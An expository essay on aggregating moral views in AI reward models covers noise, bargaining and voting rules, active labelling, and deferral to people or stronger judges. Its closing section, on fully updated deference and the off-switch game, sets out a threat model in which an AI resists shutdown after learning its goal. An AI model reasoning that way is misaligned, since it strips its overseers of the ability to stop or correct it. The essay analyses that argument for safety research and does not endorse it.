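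Noise makes fanaticism worse, because large stakes magnify errors as well as values. Suppose a view has a credence of 0.01 and each of its units is worth 1,000 points on the common scale. An error of 1 in the view's own units changes the weighted average by 0.01 × 1,000 × 1 = 10 points. The three letters differ by only half a point on average, so this error would outweigh everything the other views contribute. If 100 replies each had an independent error of this typical size, the winning reply's score would be about 25 points too high on average, and the choice would be close to random.

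A penalty on the lumped variance is even more vulnerable than the average, because a view's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its stakes rather than in proportion to them. By the law of total variance, the same noise adds 0.01 × 1,000² × 1² = 10,000 to the lumped variance, and a penalty of a quarter of that is 2,500 points. An unfamiliar reply with this much noise would lose to a familiar one whatever the other views implied, so a penalty that designers adopt to avoid disasters would make the choice depend on the least credible view.

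Shrinkage solves only the part of the problem caused by noise. If the replies' true values on the extreme view have a standard deviation of only 0.1 in its own units, the estimates are nearly all noise, and after shrinkage they typically move the average by about 0.1 points instead of 10. But if the true standard deviation is 1, the shrunken estimates still move the average by about 7 points, and the view determines almost every choice because its stakes really are that large.

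Variance normalisation removes those stakes too. In the second case, it would replace the factor of 1,000 with 1, reducing the typical contribution to 0.007 points. Critics can object that equal say is beside the point because theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that a view on which most decisions matter enormously should perhaps count for more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how views compare. They also allow that normalisation might have more modest uses, such as limiting the influence of high-stakes views whose true scale is known, or supplying a working scale for views that have no true common scale.

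The choice between these interpretations affects what a variance penalty measures. If normalisation shows how views really compare, moral variance after rescaling measures how much is at risk. If normalisation is only a working convention, a different convention would give the same reply a different moral variance, although the noise variance within each view, relative to that view's own option spread, would stay the same.

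## Moral parliaments, bargaining and voting with noisy estimates

If the welfare view and the honesty view share no unit, a designer can still decide how much influence each should have. Parliamentary and bargaining methods model a negotiation between representatives of the views, each with influence in proportion to the credence in its view. Expressing a view's values in larger numbers then gives it no extra influence. But the representatives bargain for the options their estimates favour, and a reward model's estimates are noisy.

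### From a blog post to a voting rule

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) sketched a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the egoist delegates would make concessions on what matters most to the utilitarians.

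Under plain majority rule, the egoists would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes even a small group worth persuading. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the drawbacks of choosing at random. Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor. A later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, calls the model under-specified and invites readers to formalise it together.

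Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a fuller version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a utilitarianism that counts only humans and favours the pie, 0.3 in one that counts vertebrates and favours the linguine, and 0.1 in one that counts all animals and favours the curry. The remaining 0.2 is in a rule against eating pork, which permits the other two dishes. Acting on the most probable view means eating the pie, while the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. This is a judgement about how the bargaining would go. They don't specify how strong each view's preferences are, and different strengths could change the outcome.

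Splitting a view into several versions that agree about the case does not change the result, because the delegates vote as individuals. A harder problem is that the parliament's preferences can be cyclic. Suppose three views have equal credence and rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. Considering many decisions together reduces it, but a parliament that settled every decision of a lifetime at once would be useless in practice. Newberry and Ord would convene the parliament wherever common sense suggests, and argue that some such defect is almost unavoidable if a theory is to avoid fanaticism.

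Using a real lottery would be dangerous. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a view with a credence of 0.001 that favours shutting down the internet permanently. If that view had a 0.1 per cent chance of determining each decision, the chance that it would determine at least one of 1,000 decisions would be 63 per cent, and a widely used AI system makes far more decisions than that.

### Bargaining over the letters

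Imagined debates are hard to calculate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from economics. The parties are moral views, and a disagreement point gives the value d_i that view i would get if talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution, in the version that allows unequal credences, is the option or random mixture of options that maximises

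(u_1 − d_1)^p_1 × (u_2 − d_2)^p_2 × …

Here u_i is the option's value on view i and p_i is the credence in that view. No view may end up below its disagreement value. Changing a view's unit multiplies every product by the same number, and changing its zero has no effect, so the solution needs no common scale. Two identical copies of a view have the same effect as one because their exponents add.

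There is no fact about what would happen if moral views failed to agree, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities. The choice among them greatly affects how often the system sends each bereavement letter. Suppose it sends the letter that omits the fact (reply B) with probability t and the fable (reply A) otherwise. The welfare view then gets 5 + 2t on average and the honesty view gets 5 − 2t. Let d_welfare and d_honesty be the views' payoffs if they fail to agree. With equal credences, the product of their gains over these payoffs is highest at t = (d_welfare − d_honesty) / 4.

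| What happens if talks fail | Welfare value | Honesty value | Share of reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst value among all three letters | 4.5 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Each view gets its worst value among A and B | 5 | 3 | 50% |
| The system refuses to write, assumed to be worth 2 on both views | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The top two rows differ only because of the plain letter (reply C), which is worse than A on both views and so could never be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this kind of dependence as a reason to leave such options out when setting the disagreement point.

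The bargaining model averages over factual uncertainty within each moral view before the bargaining starts. In one example, two acts have the same mean and the same total spread. The first is worth 2 or 1 on each view, depending on a fact nobody knows. The second is certain to be worth 2 on one view and 1 on the other. With disagreement values of 0 and equal credences, the first act scores 1.5 and the second scores √2, or about 1.41.

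Replies A and B have the same structure. If refusal is the disagreement point, A scores √(3 × 3) = 3, C scores √(2.5 × 2.5) = 2.5 and B scores √(5 × 1) = 2.24. A penalty on moral variance alone produced the same order. The formula produces it by maximising the credence-weighted average of log(u_i − d_i). A logarithm flattens as gains grow, so a large gain on one view does not make up for a small gain on another. The formula does not penalise noise because it averages over the noise before taking the logarithm.

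Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the method. An act that every view expects to be either wonderful or terrible scores as well as a safe act with the same average on each view. They also consider a donor who is torn between poverty relief and animal welfare and wants to split a budget. The Nash solution can recommend a split, but it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause equally high, and they doubt that people who want to split would agree. A possible defence is that if many donors tossed coins, the money would still end up divided. They reply that this addresses coordination between people, not one person's moral uncertainty. Although each bereaved friend receives only one letter, the defence seems stronger for an AI system that writes thousands of them.

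Their other main objection concerns the size of the decision. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and the table lists their values in that order.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
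| Fund homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives each view an average of 0. If she treats them as one choice, the solution is to let two die and fund work on extinction risk, which gives each view 9. A reward model has the same problem because it scores one request at a time, so there is no way to give the honesty view less influence over letters of condolence in return for more over medical advice.

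Bargaining can also lead to fanaticism. Suppose a view with 1 per cent credence wants a concession that is worth 10 points to it and would cost the majority view 1 point. If failed talks would cost the majority view 200 points more than the concession, but leave the minority view only 2 points worse off than no concession, the Nash solution grants the concession in full. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall, though they accept that a reader worried about fanaticism might disagree.

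Errors in the averages still matter, including errors in the value of refusal, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. By the formula for t, overestimating that value by 1 point on the welfare view alone would raise reply B's share from 0 to 25 per cent. Labellers rarely see refusals to write a letter of condolence, so the estimated value of refusal, which sets each side's bargaining power, may be among the least reliable.

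### Who gets a seat

Delegates in a moral parliament should represent moral views, and noise should be represented in the estimates those delegates use. A developer could easily make the mistake of treating the members of a reward model ensemble as delegates, because they already score replies and disagree. Neither Newberry and Ord nor Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss ensembles, so the case against doing this rests on arithmetic rather than experimental evidence.

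Suppose a developer trains some reward models on welfare-minded labels and others on honesty-minded labels, and gives each model one vote. Every model scores replies B and C correctly for its view, but scores for the fable scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A welfare model votes for the fable if it scores it above 7, which happens 16 per cent of the time, and otherwise votes for B. An honesty model votes for C if it scores the fable below 4.5, which happens 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise votes for the fable. The table gives the expected vote shares without bargaining.

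| Who votes | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc for each view, with equal seats and the average estimates | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ten models for each view | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Ten welfare models and twenty honesty models | 45% | 28% | 27% |

Sampling error gives reply C a fifth of the votes in the second row, although neither view prefers it to the fable. Between the second and third rows, the leading reply changes from B to A because the developer trained more models, even though both credences stay at 0.5. Fixing each view's total number of seats would prevent that change but would not remove the votes for C.

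Treating every model as a separate party in the Nash solution would bring back the lumped penalty. Suppose half the models for each view score the fable at 7 and half at 3, and refusal is worth 2. The fable then scores √(5 × 1) = 2.24, the same as reply B, and C wins among single letters with 2.5. Any party can also block an option that it scores below refusal. If errors are normally distributed, one model has a 7 per cent chance of scoring the fable below 2. The chance that at least one model does is 50 per cent with ten models and 99.9 per cent with a hundred, so training enough models would almost guarantee a veto.

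A better procedure pools each view's models, shrinks the noisy estimates and gives the result to a single bloc of delegates. If eight out of ten models favour a reply, the other two should get seats only if they represent a view with a credence of 0.2. Szabo and Modgil instead lower the credence in a view when its estimates are unreliable. This would give the view fewer seats, even though having few labels about honesty, for example, is not evidence against it.

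### Agents trained to vote

In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents to act on several moral views at once, using two voting methods. In Nash voting, each view has a budget of votes for an episode. At every step, it casts votes of any size for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of the budget. The agent multiplies each view's votes by its credence in that view and takes the action with the highest total. A separate neural network represents each view and learns by trial and error to get as much value as it can while competing with the others. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its strategy alone, not to the Nash bargaining solution.

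Credence multiplies a view's votes rather than its budget, because scaling the budget would let a view gain influence by splitting into versions that agree. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a view's budget, and views with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 get budgets of those sizes. They can cast votes of √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.6 = 0.77, so the view with more credence wins. If the smaller view splits into two equal versions that agree, they together cast 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 and win. The same problem applies to ensembles, since ten members sharing the budget of 0.4 equally could cast 10 × √0.04 = 2.

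Variance voting removes the tactics by making each view vote according to its actual values. The agent picks the action a with the highest

Σ C_i × (Q_i(a) − μ_i) / σ_i.

C_i is the credence in view i, and Q_i(a) is the total value, on that view, of taking action a and then following the agent's joint policy. μ_i is the average of Q_i across the available actions, and σ_i² is the variance across actions, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from Nash voting in which each vote uses budget in proportion to its square. If votes must be a shifted and rescaled copy of Q_i, subtracting μ_i is the shift that uses the least budget, and dividing by σ_i then uses exactly the whole budget. The proof assumes that the sequence of situations is fixed.

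They tested both methods on small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X is between 1 and 10. The agent can stand on a switch to divert it, and in some versions the agent has other options.

| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley into 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing, and X people are hit | −X | 0 |
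| Double | Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Divert the trolley into 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing, and X people are hit | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley into 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing, and X people are hit | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trigger the doomsday event | −300 | −10 |

In the classic trolley problem, the stakes did not affect the outcome under Nash voting. The view with more credence won whether one person or ten stood on the track, because each view spent its whole budget on its favourite action. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first, the views saved votes if the first was minor, so the stakes did affect the outcome. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the outcome in both set-ups.

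In the double problem, Nash voting almost never chose the obvious compromise of diverting the trolley into two people. The view with slightly more credence could always impose its first choice, either pushing the man or doing nothing. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained each view without information about which opponent it faced, the agent sometimes compromised, which suggests that tactical voting partly explained the lack of compromise. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close.

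Under variance voting, adding the doomsday option made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, even though doomsday is never the best option under either view. If the whole episode counts as one choice, adding doomsday raises σ from about 2.6 to about 140 for utilitarianism and from about 0.5 to about 4.5 for deontology. This shrinks the utilitarian vote by a factor of 54 and the deontological vote by a factor of only 9. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley therefore rises from 0.37 to 0.78. The trained agents took several steps per episode, so their thresholds may differ from these.

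Nash voting was unaffected. Removing options that every view rejects, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest for their own method, would also solve this case. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third view that favors doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the problem back.

A view can also waste influence on a step that only helps if it wins the next vote. In a further test, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie before it can push him. With ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that a view will control every later step, utilitarianism voted strongly for the lie and often lost the next vote. The agent then lied without pushing the man, which was worse than not lying on the deontological view and no better on the utilitarian one. Training each view on the actions the agent actually takes next removed the problem, except in rare cases that Ecoffet and Lehman attribute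 to unstable training.

The evidence is qualitative. Each result comes from a single training run, and where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Nash voting never settled on two double trolley problems in a row. Ecoffet and Lehman also construct an example in which variance voting cannot settle, because each choice changes the variances in a way that favours the other choice.

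More importantly for noisy reward models, they supplied the credences and the value of every outcome. The networks had to learn which actions lead to which outcomes, but the values each view assigned to those outcomes contained no error. The experiments therefore did not include the kind of estimation noise that comes from preference labels.

### What noise would do to the votes

When a view has a limited number of votes, noisy estimates of the stakes can lead its delegate to use them on the wrong request. Suppose the welfare and honesty views have equal credence, and each has a delegate with 10 votes to divide between two requests. The welfare delegate puts 5 on each, so the honesty delegate can win only one. For the honesty view, the true stakes are 4 points on the first request and 2 on the second, but a noisy estimate puts the second at 6. Its delegate therefore puts the votes on the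 second request, gaining 2 points and giving up 4. If both estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the delegate would choose the wrong request 24 per cent of the time.

The problem grows with more requests because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Shrinkage also helps here. With two requests, suppose the first estimate is reliable, the second has a noise variance of 4, and stakes on comparable requests average 3 with a variance of 1. The second estimate then shrinks from 6 to 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6, and the honesty view correctly prioritizes the first request.

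Variance voting has no vote budget to misspend, but errors about options that nobody would choose can change its result. If a reward model valued doomsday at −600 instead of −300 on the utilitarian view, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people would rise from 0.78 to 0.87. An error of this size would be unsurprising, because training data would contain few examples of such an option. These figures are calculated from the published rules, and Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments did not test them.

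### Language models as delegates

More recent work uses language models to represent the moral views. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge actions from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each action open to an agent, the model assigns a degree of belief, under each perspective, that the action is best. A formula combines the five sets of numbers into a reward, and training penalizes the agent for moving too far from a policy that already does the basic task.

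The formula comes from engineering, where it is used to combine readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others, adjusts the weights for how spread out each source's beliefs are, and then applies Dempster's rule, a standard way to pool evidence. The method measures conflict between views separately from indecision within a view, but it combines both into one weight and returns one reward. Neither measure captures estimation error, since a perspective can be decisive and mistaken.

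Treating moral views as sensors also means treating disagreement between them as a fault. If four thermometers agree and a fifth does not, the fifth is probably broken, but a lone dissenting moral view may reflect something the others missed. Dempster's rule also gives a more confident result as agreeing sources are added. If five sources each give one action 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, the rule returns 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.88, and with a sixth it returns 0.92. This is reasonable for independent readings of one temperature, but when the sources are prompts to a single language model, it makes the reward depend on how many perspectives the developer thought to write.

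Dubey and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should comfort five crying babies without waking six sleeping ones. In the other, a car on a busy road should rescue trapped grandmothers without hitting other cars or changing lanes too often. Compared with a majority vote, the highest belief and a plain average, their formula did best on most of the ethical goals, though not on lane changes. Both tasks had agreed-upon right answers, such as letting babies sleep, so the results provide little evidence about cases where the perspectives conflict.

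The delegates' own judgements were noisy. GPT-4o-mini sometimes correctly identified a sleeping baby to the right and stated that waking it would violate its moral goals, but still recommended going right because the milk was in that direction, even when going up would have brought the robot just as close. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. No moral view favours going right in that case, but GPT-4o-mini's mistake entered the reward as if one did. Dubey and colleagues also set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, which makes results easier to reproduce but hides variation that might have exposed such errors.

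Letting the delegates talk can introduce a further error. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), language models discussed a moral scenario, tried to agree on how acceptable a decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, and then gave private scores. Groups were more utilitarian than models that judged alone. If discussion itself biases verdicts in one direction, averaging over more debates would not remove the bias, and a designer could mistake it for the result of fair bargaining between the views.

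## Gathering more labels or handing the decision to people

The penalties, averages and votes described so far are ways to choose a reply without reducing the uncertainty. A developer can also try to reduce it by collecting more labels, or have the system pass uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person. Both options cost money, and developers often use the reward variance to decide which cases to spend it on.

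### Choosing what to label next

In active learning, the reward model scores a pool of replies and estimates how uncertain each score is. A rule picks two replies based on what the model has yet to learn, a labeller compares them, and developers retrain the model before the next round. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats this as an experimental design problem and adds that developers can also choose which labeller to ask.

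Suppose labellers in the bereavement example rate each letter directly, and every rating has an error variance of 4. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up across independent ratings. The fable (reply A) starts with a precision of 1/4 and gains 1/4 from each rating, so after n ratings its noise variance is 4/(n + 1). Four ratings reduce it from 4 to 0.8. The moral variance of the letter that leaves out the fact (reply B) stays at 4 however many ratings are collected.

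If each new rating goes to the reply with the largest lumped variance, A and B start out tied. After A gets one rating, its variance is 2 and B's is 4, so every later rating goes to B. A gets at most one rating out of a budget of 100.

If the designer sends A when its updated estimate is above 5 and B otherwise, and the errors are normally distributed, one rating of A raises the expected value of the choice by 0.56 points and four ratings raise it by 0.71. Perfect knowledge of A's value would raise it by only 0.80, and ratings of B would not raise it at all.

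Whether a real system has this problem depends on how the disagreement affects its variance. If an ensemble's members train on pooled labels, they soon agree about B, and the rule stops selecting it for labelling even though the moral question is still open. If the members learn from different groups of labellers, they never agree, and the rule keeps selecting B. *RewardUQ* also lists methods that treat a pair as uncertain when the two scores are close. These methods would keep selecting the pair of B and the plain letter (reply C), because labellers choose B in 55 per cent of comparisons, so the scores stay close however many comparisons they make.

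*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on replies from 30 open language models, using an ensemble of small networks on a shared, frozen base to estimate uncertainty. One existing rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. If the range covers one standard deviation either side of the mean, A's chance of beating C runs from 18 to 92 per cent. Four ratings of A would narrow that range from 74 percentage points to 40. B's range would stay at 74 points if its moral variance counted as uncertainty.

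Melikidze and colleagues got better results from two new rules that look for pairs in which one reply may be much better than the other. With these rules, their pipeline matched or beat earlier ways of building datasets with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. A language model supplied all the labels, and every member of the ensemble learned from them, so the rules were responding to estimation noise. The new rules would still have the same problem. One of them picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one reply beats the other, and if the variance is lumped together, B's optimistic value of 7 never comes down.

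Other recent work also assumes that labels are evidence about one reward function. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, update the reward model's uncertainty after every answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy readings. The step from 4 to 0.8 above is the simplest case of such a filter. The full calculation would take too much computation for a large neural network, so Zhou and Biyik track only a small subspace of its parameters.

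### The noisy television

Researchers who build exploring agents ran into a similar problem decades ago. A "curious" agent gets a reward for visiting places where it predicts badly, on the assumption that it has something to learn there. If one room contains a television showing random static, the agent's predictions there never improve, and it may stay in front of the screen indefinitely.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, have the agent predict how noisy each observation will be, and subtract that from its reward:

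curiosity reward = squared prediction error − η × predicted noise variance.

The weight η sets how much of the noise to subtract. In one test, a network saw a handwritten digit and had to predict the next image. A 0 led to the same image, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The ordinary curiosity reward stayed much larger for the random images, while the corrected reward became equal for both kinds. In a simulated maze with a television the agent could switch on, only the corrected agent explored much of the maze.

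With η set to 1, the formula handles the letters well if the ratings are pooled. A new rating of A has an expected squared error of 8, of which 4 comes from noise in the rating and 4 from ignorance about A. Subtracting the noise leaves a reward of 4, which falls to 0.8 after four ratings. Every rating of B is 2 points from the mean of 5, so the squared error and the predicted noise are both 4 and the reward is 0. The remainder in each case is epistemic uncertainty, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues equate with the information an agent can expect to gain from the next observation.

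The subtraction fails if one network learns from welfare-minded labellers and another from honesty-minded ones, because the disagreement between the two groups then looks like epistemic uncertainty. An older remedy would still work, because it rewards the fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself, and for B the error does not fall.

Either remedy stops the pointless questions about B by treating a moral dispute as estimation noise, but the designer's credence stays at 0.5. A developer who sees that the questions have stopped could easily conclude that someone has settled the dispute.

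### Evidence about moral views

If more labels do not help with B, "moral information" might. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use this term for anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments, experiences and intuitions. They calculate its value as decision analysts do for a weather forecast, by taking the expected value with the information and subtracting the expected value of the best choice without it.

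In the letters case, someone who learned which view was true would send B if it was the welfare view and A if it was the honesty view. The expected value is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6, 1 point more than without the information. Perfect moral information is worth more here than perfect information about the fable. An argument that favours the true view with probability q is worth 2q − 1 points, so one that is right 75 per cent of the time is worth half a point.

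When one option is clearly ahead, weak evidence may be worth nothing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a foundation that can give $10 million to a malaria charity or to campaigns for cage-free hens. The malaria grant would produce the equivalent of 100,000 years of healthy life. The foundation's leader has a credence of 0.01 that better conditions for one hen are worth a hundredth of a year of healthy life, which gives the hen campaigns an expected value of 38,000 years.

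| Chance that the weight of philosophical argument is right | Most the leader should pay to learn what it favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

At 70 per cent, the malaria grant would stay ahead even after an argument in favour of the hens, so the leader would choose it either way.

The reliability figure is the weak point, because moral conclusions can't be checked against known correct answers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest looking at how often past study has changed a person's mind. They also report Tarsney's objection that such changes may only show that the person was overconfident. Deliberation among people can bring out arguments that no individual had considered, but a shift in opinion after discussion, such as the language models' shift toward utilitarianism in groups, is not in itself evidence that the new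 opinion is better.

Labels could also count as moral evidence, as in the earlier example of a hundred independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. But no number of labels can test the assumption that the judges are right that often.

The credence may also be impossible to shift. LessWrong's page *Moral uncertainty* argues that such uncertainty does not function as uncertainty. In its example, an agent's true goal depends on a coin that someone tossed inside a sealed box and then blew up. Because the agent can never discover the result, it always acts as if it had one fixed goal, the average of the two possible goals. Reply B would then keep a value of 5 permanently.

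These calculations also need a common scale for the two views. If a point on the honesty view were worth half a point on the welfare view, learning the true view would be worth 0.5 points instead of 1. In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Harris (2021) measures how much information is worth by the most a rational agent would give up for it, but sets aside information about value. Harris thinks moral views are only sometimes comparable, so any extension to moral uncertainty would have to go case by case.

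Following a reasonable rule can also mean turning down free moral information. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell, 2021) includes an example in which Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or toss a coin for a prize worth 96. She gives equal credence to ordinary expected utility theory and a risk-averse theory, and an oracle offers to tell her which is correct.

| Option | Ordinary theory | Risk-averse theory | Average |
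|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then follow the true theory | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Rita therefore maximises expected choiceworthiness by not asking. One way to fix this is to count each theory's evaluation only in cases where that theory is true, which raises the value of asking to (48 + 32) / 2 = 40. But Russell shows that, in general, a rule that always favours learning the answers to normative questions cannot also always favour learning the answers to factual ones. This conflict does not affect the letters as long as, on both moral views, a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes.

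Deliberation also takes time. Harris describes every decision as a forced choice between acting now and deliberating further, and thinks it would be silly to deliberate for long over a five-cent coin in the gutter. A user who needs a letter today cannot wait for a moral question to be settled. A designer who sets the reward for 10,000 such letters has more reason to deliberate, because the argument worth half a point per letter is worth 5,000 points in total.

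### Passing a case to a stronger judge

A system can also abstain when its variance exceeds a threshold and hand the case to people. With a threshold of 3 on the lumped variance, it would hand over both A and B at first. After one rating of the fable, it would decide A itself but continue to hand over B indefinitely.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a fast reward model compares two replies and passes the comparison to a slower reasoning language model only when one kind of uncertainty is high. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge replies by content rather than style, a leading reward model was right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9 per cent of the time. Using it for every comparison would slow training too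 much, but sending it the uncertain ones produced more accurate preferences than sending it the same number at random, and also improved the policies trained on the results.

Epistemic uncertainty triggers the switch. The fast model divides its estimate of the reward difference by

u = √(1 + λ × variance due to limited training data),

where λ is a scaling factor, and passes on the pair if u is above a threshold. A small reward difference does not trigger the switch, because Xu and colleagues regard the resulting uncertainty as inherent in human preferences and doubt that a judge could reduce it.

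An unfamiliar fable would go to the judge, which is sensible. A choice between B and C would stay with the fast model if it had seen many similar pairs, however evenly labellers split on them. This avoids a call to the judge that would not settle the moral question, but the fast model then prefers B by 0.21, a gap that is wrong on both moral views, without alerting anyone.

Passing on the lumped variance could be worse. The judge would decide about B according to whatever moral leanings its training gave it. Xu and colleagues assume that the judge is reliable and give its verdicts high confidence, so the policy would learn from a moral dispute as if the dispute had a clear answer.

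### When a person's answer helps

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot that serves a person has reason to let that person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. A person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so

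gain from deferring = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0).

Suppose an action's utility U is +3 or −1 with equal chance. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 1. If it defers to a person who knows U, she stops the action in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, a gain of 0.5. If she is as unsure as the robot, she always allows the action because its expected value is positive, and deferring gains nothing. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring loses 0.5.

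Real people fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. In the same example, deferring yields a gain of 0.29 when β is 1, a gain of 0.04 when β is 2, and a loss of 0.11 when β is 3. They illustrate this with a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

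A and B may each be 2.5 points better than C, the plain letter, or 1.5 points worse, so asking someone who knows which is the case gains 0.75 points on average. For A, the fable, that person may well be the user, who knows whether the friend would like it. For B, it is someone who knows whether honesty outweighs comfort. Asking someone with a credence of 0.5 in each view gains nothing. Asking someone who is confident but no more likely than chance to be right loses 0.25 points on average, because half the time that person blocks a letter that is better than C on average.

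However, the game defines U as the action's value to the human. If the system's purpose is to serve the user's own values, then the user's moral view is a fact the system has yet to learn, and asking about B gains the full 0.75. On this definition, the uncertainty about B is no longer moral. A developer who wants the system to do what is right, whatever the user thinks, cannot define U this way. There may still be good reason to let people decide about B, such as their right to choose what they tell their friends. That reason does not depend on their knowing the answer, and the formula does not include it.

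Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that learns what a person values from their choices. In 1,000 simulations, the robot saw 30 noisy preferences and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. It never deferred when it used only a single best estimate of the person's values, but sometimes did when it also tracked its uncertainty. Three ways of calculating that uncertainty gave similar results. Each simulated person had one fixed set of values, so the deferrals were caused by estimation noise.

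They also consider a person with several competing values. If the person never makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal with a single value. Under the same conditions with several values, they prove only that no alternative to deferring is better on every value. B is better than C for welfare but worse for honesty, so neither is better on both values, and the theory does not determine what the person should do when the robot asks.

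### Fully updated deference

Deferring helps because the system is uncertain, so the gain shrinks as the system learns. If the fable's estimated lead over C stays at half a point, asking someone who knows its true value gains 0.57 points at first, 0.16 after four ratings and 0.0004 after 99, when almost any effort or delay in asking would outweigh the gain.

LessWrong's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to object to relying on uncertainty for control. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated.

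Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is the right one, and believes that people tend to act on the right one. If its only choices were to pursue its best guess or to let people shut it down, it might accept shutdown. But it can do better by staying on, learning the right goal from watching people, and then pursuing that goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

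This is dangerous because the goals the AI considers may not include the right one. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. More evidence would make it confident about the colour but wouldn't make it doubt the paperclips. Likewise, if every model in a reward model ensemble shares an error, the system has no reason to ask people about it.

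LessWrong argues that an AI whose moral uncertainty no observation can resolve has no reason to defer to people, because it can't learn anything about the right goal from their behaviour, and that it will average over the possibilities instead. If people's behaviour does reveal the right goal, the AI can learn it and then stop deferring.

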